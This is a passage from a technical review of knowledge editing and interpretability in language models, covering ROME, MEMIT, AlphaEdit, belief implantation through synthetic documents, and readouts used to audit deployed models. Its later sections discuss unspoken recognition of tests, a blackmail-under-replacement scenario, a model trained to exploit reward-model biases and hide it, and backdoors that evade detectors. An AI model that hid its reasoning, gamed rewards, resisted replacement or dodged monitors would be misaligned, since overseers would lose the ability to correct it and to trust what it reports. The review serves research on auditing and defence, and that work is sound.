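AlphaEdit is a large improvement in Llama 3 and a smaller one in GPT-J, where MEMIT already performed well. But the neighbour score in Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points with AlphaEdit. An update that didn't affect the neighbours' keys would not have lowered that score, so AlphaEdit's guarantee evidently doesn't cover many of them.

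Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores with the original code, and the method also worked on Qwen2.5 3B and two small Llama 3.2 models. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 45% of cases, and on Phi-3 the edits hardly changed this percentage. Gemma 2 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so a change to the output matrix doesn't reach the stream as a simple addition. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is why the edits fail. For Phi-3, they suspect that the method gets the wrong keys because the model combines several weight matrices into one. They didn't test either explanation by changing the architecture.

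### Editing diffusion language models

All the models so far generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) examines whether causal tracing and MEMIT also work on these models. It pairs each diffusion model with a left-to-right model of the same size and depth: LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

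In all four models, causal tracing found the strongest early effect in early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Qwen and Dream also showed a smaller contribution from early attention, which partly agrees with Choe and colleagues' findings in Qwen models. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the subject's last token. The information could have collected elsewhere, because every position in a diffusion model can draw on the whole subject.

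The results for longer answers did not carry over. Park and Jo inserted facts with new answers of one to four tokens and checked whether the model generated those answers, which is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | LLaDA 8B with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | not needed |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% |
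| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% |

Suppose the new answer is "Inter Miami". The search for the new value covers only the state where both positions are masked, but LLaDA fills in one position first and then predicts the other from the half-finished answer. To check this explanation, Park and Jo took edits after which the model predicted every token correctly from the fully masked state, and filled in the first correct token. In 33–53% of these cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong.

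Their correction fills in random parts of the answer during the search and leaves the formula for the weights unchanged. It also raised AlphaEdit's success on four-token answers in LLaDA from 34% to 91%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since only the search changed. Paraphrases remained harder, and MEMIT's four-token edits to LLaDA carried over to them only 36% of the time with the correction. Most of the problem would not have shown up on CounterFact, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA.

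### Other models and other uses

ROME can be applied to models other than transformers, since any matrix can serve as a key-value memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several kinds of matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to change moral judgements rather than facts in GPT-2 XL, with a key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. It skips causal tracing and edits the layer that a software library sets by default.

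The form of the update can also reveal an edit, because every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector. In the worked example, that vector is (1, 0). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use edits to study the model. They compute an attribution graph for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Gemma 2 2B, use MEMIT to move the tower to Rome, and recompute the graph with the same transcoder. Features that become active after the edit may represent "Rome", and those that become inactive may represent "Paris". Most of the graph changes, so they keep only features that change more than nearly all features do on prompts about neighbouring subjects. The edit succeeded even though Gemma 2 normalises its MLP outputs, so normalisation alone does not prevent such edits.

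To test the selection, they increased the values of the top 5% of the remaining "new answer" features in the unedited model, across 24 facts. This raised the new answer's logit by 8.2, compared with 4.9 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Choosing features by influence worked better for suppressing the old answer. The transcoder is less accurate for the edited model on the edited prompts, so some apparent changes may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

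## Does an edit change what the model knows?

Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with ROME edits only on average, and averages can agree even when the results for individual facts do not. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods fact by fact and found almost no relation between them.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returns when one restores the MLP writes of five neighbouring layers. They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated a rewrite score:

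(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Edits did not generally work better where the tracing effect was larger, although they should if an edit had to replace the stored fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

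ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This leaves little variation to explain, which weakens any correlation. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighbour scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with fine-tuning instead of ROME.

They also tried to make editing more like tracing, which restores a true answer rather than inserting a false one. They erased true answers, strengthened them, and trained the model to give them even when noise hid the subject. The tracing effect helped most in predicting edit success on the last task, which most resembles tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

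One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. Suppose the middle layers add 5 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit that makes any one layer add 10 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer but leaves the contribution to "Seattle" in place. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this surprising because later layers depend on what earlier ones supply. Lad and colleagues later found that models tolerate swapping neighbouring middle layers, which makes it less surprising.

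Tracing and editing may identify different things. Tracing finds where a run carries information about the answer, while editing finds where a change has the most effect. Tracing could therefore be correct without helping to choose which layer to edit. It did help to choose the position, which is the subject's last token.

### One fact in several wordings

The traced layer can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers:

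| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Two wordings of the Space Needle's location gave different layers, 18 and 14. These few hand-picked examples all fall in the same broad region of the network, so they are evidence against storage in a single layer but hardly any evidence against storage in that region.

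Benz and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow an edited fact through the layers. In the unedited model, the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" first produced a related word at layer 39, where "Cape", probably from "Cape Town", ranked eighth. "South" became the top word at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, which is 18 layers before "South" reached the top in the unedited model.

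They conclude that the model does not process the inserted fact like one it learned in training. The example is good evidence that an edit can produce the intended word in an unusual way, but it can't show how often this happens. It also lacks a control. "Germany" might reach the top early for people born there too. Comparing the result for Musk after the edit with results for those people would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the word.

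Friedman and Song edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and found signs that the edit affected more than the word "Rome". The features that became active included some for Caesar and the legions, for Romulus and Remus, and for rival popes. Those that became inactive included features for the French Revolution and for French port cities. However, some of these features may become active whenever the model is about to name the city, and a few others appeared after a dozen unrelated edits, which suggests that they respond to the editing itself.

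### Consequences of an edit

Changing one fact should change others that depend on it. If Lionel Messi joins a team in Miami, the league he plays in changes too, and probably the country he lives in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they built a benchmark of 5,000 edits and tested three editing methods on five models. The edits usually changed the chosen fact but often failed to change what followed from it. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors.

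The table uses their example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores come from *SUIT* (2025), which ran the benchmark on 100 edits to well-known subjects.

| What the test checks | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 19% | 21% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 26% | 48% |
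| Indirect references to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 13% | 100% |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 7% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 22% | 60% |

*SUIT*'s method also scored zero on indirect references. The way these edits work would explain this. The edited MLP produces the new value when it receives a key computed from the subject's name, but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince. The model may identify the founder only after the edited layers have run, which is the problem Biran and colleagues found in two-step questions. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% may also be based on few test questions.

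The best method in Cohen and colleagues' comparison put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Models drew more of the right conclusions this way than after weight edits, though far from all of them. Part of the failure therefore comes from the edits rather than from the models' ability to reason. An edit can give the model a new answer to a familiar question without enabling it to use the new fact in other ways.

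### Testing edits under ordinary conditions

Even answering the direct question is harder for an edited model than most benchmarks suggest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct Llama 2 7B Chat's wrong answers. The edited model was right 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

Two features of the usual tests account for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of the answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test gives the model "Horacio" before checking for "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything wrong that the model adds. Yang and colleagues instead let the model write freely until it stopped and had another language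 model judge the result. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in Llama 3 8B.

| Method | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, free writing | Real questions, usual test | Real questions, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 1.8 |

GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, fails because the model gives the right answer and then continues with false information. Such methods lower the average, so 38.5% understates how well ROME and MEMIT work with a single edit. All the methods did badly when edits accumulated, with an average success rate of about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row.

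### Collapse after one edit or thousands

A single edit can severely damage a model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that China is in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. Earlier research had traced such collapses to edits whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Two other edits did no damage, which fits this pattern. The subject of one, Sri Lanka, was at the start of the prompt but has more than one token. The subject of the other, Germany, is a single token but was in the middle of the prompt.

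The ROME formula divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. In the China edit, this number and the size of the update were both outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand, because the original code computed keys inconsistently. A corrected version avoids the collapse, so the fault was in the code rather than in the idea behind ROME.

Damage from many edits is harder to avoid. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives the scores for the inserted CounterFact statements, in per cent.

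| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

By 5,000 edits, all four models had fallen to chance. GPT-J's recovery is strange because further edits shouldn't repair a model that has lost thousands of earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error. An error is plausible partly because all four models have nearly identical scores at 5,000 edits.

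Other tests point to lasting damage in Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes/no reading questions from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. The mostly gradual decline supports the claim that AlphaEdit is more robust than ROME or MEMIT, but AlphaEdit did not prevent damage over thousands of edits.

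Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the reported quality of the edited models' text, even at 2,000 edits. The published code seemed to mishandle prompts of different lengths when generating text in batches. Replacing that part brought the unedited models' scores close to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. It is unclear whether another fault in the code or the editing itself is responsible.

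### Protecting other predictions and editing rules

AlphaEdit protects a sample of keys inside the model. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) protects the model's output probabilities instead. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" 60%, "Portland" 30% and "Paris" 10%, and an edit should raise "Paris" to 85%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain how the other 15% is divided. KLOD penalises changes in the ratio between the other words, so "Seattle" should end up near 10% and "Portland" near 5%. It also stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, and it penalises changes to the predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

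After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, KLOD preserved 44.8% of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with less than 2% for the two most similar fine-tuning methods. It inserted 99.7% of the facts, though the main test used teacher forcing. The edits carried over to paraphrases only 47% of the time, versus 56–58% for the other two methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, KLOD did better on both measures. Despite the large improvement in preservation, KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions in both models.

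Rules are harder to edit than single facts because a model can express the same rule in several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, changed 200 rules of mathematics and physics. For example, they changed the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers to √(a + b). The edited model should give this formula, describe it in words and use it to calculate 5 from 16 and 9.

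Causal tracing in GPT-J gave the strongest effects in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for worked examples. The researchers therefore edited formulas and descriptions in early layers and examples in middle layers. The results for Qwen2 7B show how much this choice of layers contributed:

| Method | Rule consistent across all forms | Rule applied correctly to numbers |
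|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form on its own | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| All three forms, same layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| All three forms, layers chosen by tracing | 87.6% | 64.6% |

Inserting all three forms seems to account for most of the gain in consistency. Matching the layers added 14 percentage points on numerical examples, and about 6 in Llama 3 8B. The benefit of matching partly contradicts Hase and colleagues, though the tracing here distinguishes kinds of prompt rather than individual facts. A stricter test would reverse the arrangement by editing the examples in early layers. If that worked as well, spreading the edit over more layers would explain the gain from matching.

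### Training on synthetic documents

The main alternative to rewriting chosen weights is to train the model on text in which the new fact is true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a language model first writes news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that take the fact for granted. The target model then trains on about 10,000 of these documents per fact, the same way it originally trained on ordinary text.

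This takes far more compute than a ROME edit, but it addresses some of ROME's weaknesses. The documents can mention the fact indirectly and describe its consequences, so the model doesn't have to derive them all from one sentence.

The same paper compares this with a variant that takes less compute, which trains a model to treat whatever a marked part of its prompt states as true. The variant worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact. But over several turns, a user could argue the model out of the fact more easily than they could models trained on documents about that one fact. Resistance to argument is a stricter test of belief than completing a sentence, and ROME's usual benchmarks don't include it.

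Training can change a model's beliefs even when the model recognizes the training documents as synthetic. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning saying so. Rewriting the documents to look more natural had little effect on these ratings. Training on the documents still changed the model's beliefs, and afterwards it rated documents about its new facts as more realistic than before.

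### Can a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Edits have succeeded in different layers. KLOD changes a single matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, well after the early-to-middle MLPs where causal tracing has its strongest early effect. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B invented facts by training small additions to its weights in one quarter of the layers at a time. The model answered direct and reworded questions correctly 52% of the time after training in late layers, 32% after training in early layers, and 90% after training across all layers. They warn that this doesn't show where the facts are stored, and learning a new fact may differ from overwriting an old one.

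*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests whether a successful edit shows where a model represents something, using truthfulness instead of a single fact. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and added a vector to each head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same treatment of 16 random heads often had no effect. Such a result is usually taken as evidence that the probes found where the model represents truthfulness.

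Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vectors with edits they trained to work as well as possible. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did editing many sets of 16 random heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The earlier contrast had come from weak edits, which worked only where the probes could find a good vector.

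A trained edit can add information that the location never held, so its success shows only that the location can influence the output. To support the claim that a location stores a fact, an edit there should at least work better than equally thorough edits elsewhere. ROME fails this test in GPT-J, where it succeeds at nearly every layer. The evidence that models recall facts in early and middle MLPs therefore comes from experiments on unedited models, such as causal tracing and Geva and colleagues' blocking of attention. These experiments support a broad region rather than a specific location for each fact.

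## Can these readings explain and check a deployed model?

Developers monitor deployed models mainly through what the models write and do. Often one language model reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. This works less well when a model can solve problems without writing out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. For example, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its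 reasoning into words.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use, so developers would like to detect such recognition from the residual stream.

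### Describing a vector in words

The lenses in earlier sections turn a stream vector into a ranked list of tokens. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns it into a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes the vector. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training repeats these steps:

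1. Take a stream vector h from a middle or late layer of the original model and scale it to length one.
2. Insert a scaled copy of h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and let the verbalizer write a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear map with an offset turns its stream vector at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
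4. Compute the error |h − ĥ|². Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce it, and train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean vector)

If the vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8.

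This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a code that people can't read, and in early experiments some runs did produce garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage, and they start by training both copies on the resulting summaries. This training alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. During the reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far.

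To check whether the finished descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

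The reading led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Only training without them could prove that they were the cause.

In a second case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for 92 at the tool's output. The descriptions referred to deception only at the reported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That seems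 reasonable, though it relies heavily on where a word appears in the output of a method that sometimes produces false details.

Researchers can also use an NLA to change the stream. In one experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the stream at that token produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did.

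The reward experiment is better evidence than a similar one on a rhyming couplet, where changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the model's rhyme about half the time. The "mouse" vector may simply have promoted the word "mouse", whereas "penalty" has no such direct link to odd numbers. In the reward experiment, however, small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even answers, and the behaviour did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

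### Unspoken recognition of tests

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted the transcript as aware if the description of even one of these tokens referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives some of the rates:

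| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the coding test for destructive actions, the model never mentioned being tested. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested.

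Counting a transcript as aware because of just one of its 50 descriptions could easily inflate these rates. If each description had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are rarer than that, at least in that setting.

The verbalizer is itself a language model trained on text about benchmarks, so it might add "benchmark" even if the vector contains only "multiple-choice chemistry question". This possibility is harder to exclude. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, and the measured awareness stayed the same or fell. This result doesn't settle the matter, because the rewriting also removed the format that the verbalizer could have recognised. Steering provides somewhat better evidence. When the researchers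 added or subtracted a direction for being tested and left the prompts unchanged, the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in writing. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

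### Finding a hidden motive

A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeds if it discovers that the model is knowingly exploiting the flaws of reward models.

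Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them. The NLA's training text did not include the invented study, but its starting weights came from the audited model and already contained some knowledge of the study.

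The gap is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers had also changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the game to count evidence from the model's internals, which is fair but favours methods that supply it. An NLA just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while one two-thirds of the way through revealed only particular biases. When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, a plain search usually found the invented study almost at once, and the NLA didn't help. NLAs are therefore most useful when the incriminating data is missing or hard to find.

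Producing these readings for everything a deployed model writes would take too much compute. Describing every token of a 2,000-token answer would take about a million tokens of output. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. A linear probe needs one dot product per token, so it can run continuously, but someone first has to decide what it should detect.

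### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false.

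Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model was thinking, which may be just as unreliable.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Researchers trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, starting one from deliberately bad summaries, such as one that described a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, 99.3% of this NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it rebuilt the vectors almost as accurately as an NLA with a normal start. This is possible because the reconstructor only needs descriptions to be consistent. If "dogs" always stands for recipes, it can learn to turn "dogs" back into the vector for a recipe. Anthropic's paraphrasing test can't rule out such a code, because changing "dogs" to "canines" might well preserve it.

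Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. In Anthropic's larger models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the descriptions became somewhat more useful for predicting known properties. Accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. So the Qwen results may not carry over to larger models. But both sets of results suggest that the descriptions get much of their information from the initial summaries and rather little from the reconstruction objective.

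### Asking about one vector

An activation oracle also receives a stream vector in place of a token, but it answers a researcher's question about that vector, such as what language the text is in. Training it requires questions with known answers. In one dataset, an early message asks the assistant to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply. The oracle then receives a vector from later in the conversation and answers questions about how the assistant responds. Training an NLA doesn't require such answers, because its reconstruction can always be compared with the original vector.

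A researcher can ask the oracle about the property they care about, which an NLA may leave out, but the question suggests an answer. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian had no such hint.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from several versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, and all of them did better than an oracle trained from the ordinary model. First training the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before the vector took less compute and often worked just as well. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. In a test about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle attributed the assistant's answer to how memorable a brand name was.

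### What the J-lens found in audits

The J-lens takes much less compute than an NLA, because reading a vector requires only one matrix product before the unembedding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens when the model's text expressed nothing of the kind. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared too, as if the model had recognised the scenario as a test. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

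When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the representations behind words like "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. They conclude that the model's recognition that it was being tested had suppressed these tendencies.

In his review of the paper, Nanda objects that the ablation may change the model's behaviour by changing what it writes. Without the J-lens vector for "fictional", the model is less likely to write that the scenario is fictional, and that omission alone could change its later behaviour because its output depends on its earlier text. The result would then be weak evidence of an unspoken belief. Nanda still expects a real effect in the same direction, because the unaltered model never blackmailed anyone, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test. A more direct check would compare only the runs in which the model doesn't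 mention a test, before and after the ablation.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the idea to change a model, by training it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during those conversations, and ablating the new representations undid most of the improvement. Nanda considers the technique promising but thinks it is weak evidence for the paper's main claims, since researchers could have arrived at it from several theories of how models work.

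### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 or any other ordinary model really believed it was in a test, so researchers can't calculate how often a reading is right. They therefore also build model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular trait.

Donnelly and colleagues built one from Qwen3.5 27B. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The sign therefore shows whether the model treated each prompt as a test. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family.

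| Prompts | No other hint | Told that it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, real conversations with a chatbot | 14.8% | 62.1% |

They then tried to predict the sign from the residual stream before the model produced it, using ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readings, and activation oracles. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen response with the sign above a randomly chosen response without it. None of the methods consistently beat the 0.5 expected from guessing.

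This is a serious failure, because the model mostly relied on obvious cues. But the test was also harder than a real audit in one respect. The researchers fitted all the methods on the original Qwen model to keep them from learning what the sign meant, whereas a developer could fit a lens on the model being audited. Without a hint, the sign appeared on nearly every exam question but on few harmful requests, so the label is narrower than its name suggests and mainly shows that a prompt looks like an exam. A lens that adds up the scores of words about evaluation could miss that. The J-lens may still reveal that a model recognizes a test in particular transcripts, as Gurnee and colleagues report, without being reliable enough to sort thousands of them. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs.

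In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They planted several in Qwen3.5 4B, including one that inserts a chosen topic into normal answers. Their methods compare the altered model with the original and don't require knowing the trigger. The best one subtracts the original weights from the altered ones, finds the directions that this difference writes most strongly into the residual stream, and decodes them with a refined J-lens. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the ten top-ranked words named the hidden behaviour.

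A much simpler baseline did as well on the unmodified backdoors. It lists the tokens that the altered model predicts more strongly than the original on ordinary text, and needs no access to the stream. The internal method was better only when the attacker had trained the backdoored model to match the original on prompts without the trigger, which removes the differences that the baseline relies on. No single method withstood both this training and a reordering of the MLP's neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but defeats the weight comparison by making a neuron-by-neuron subtraction meaningless.

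Using these rankings also requires already knowing which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to pick it out of the lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger ranked it just as high in these harmless controls, so the method had detected the trigger's presence in the training data rather than a backdoor.

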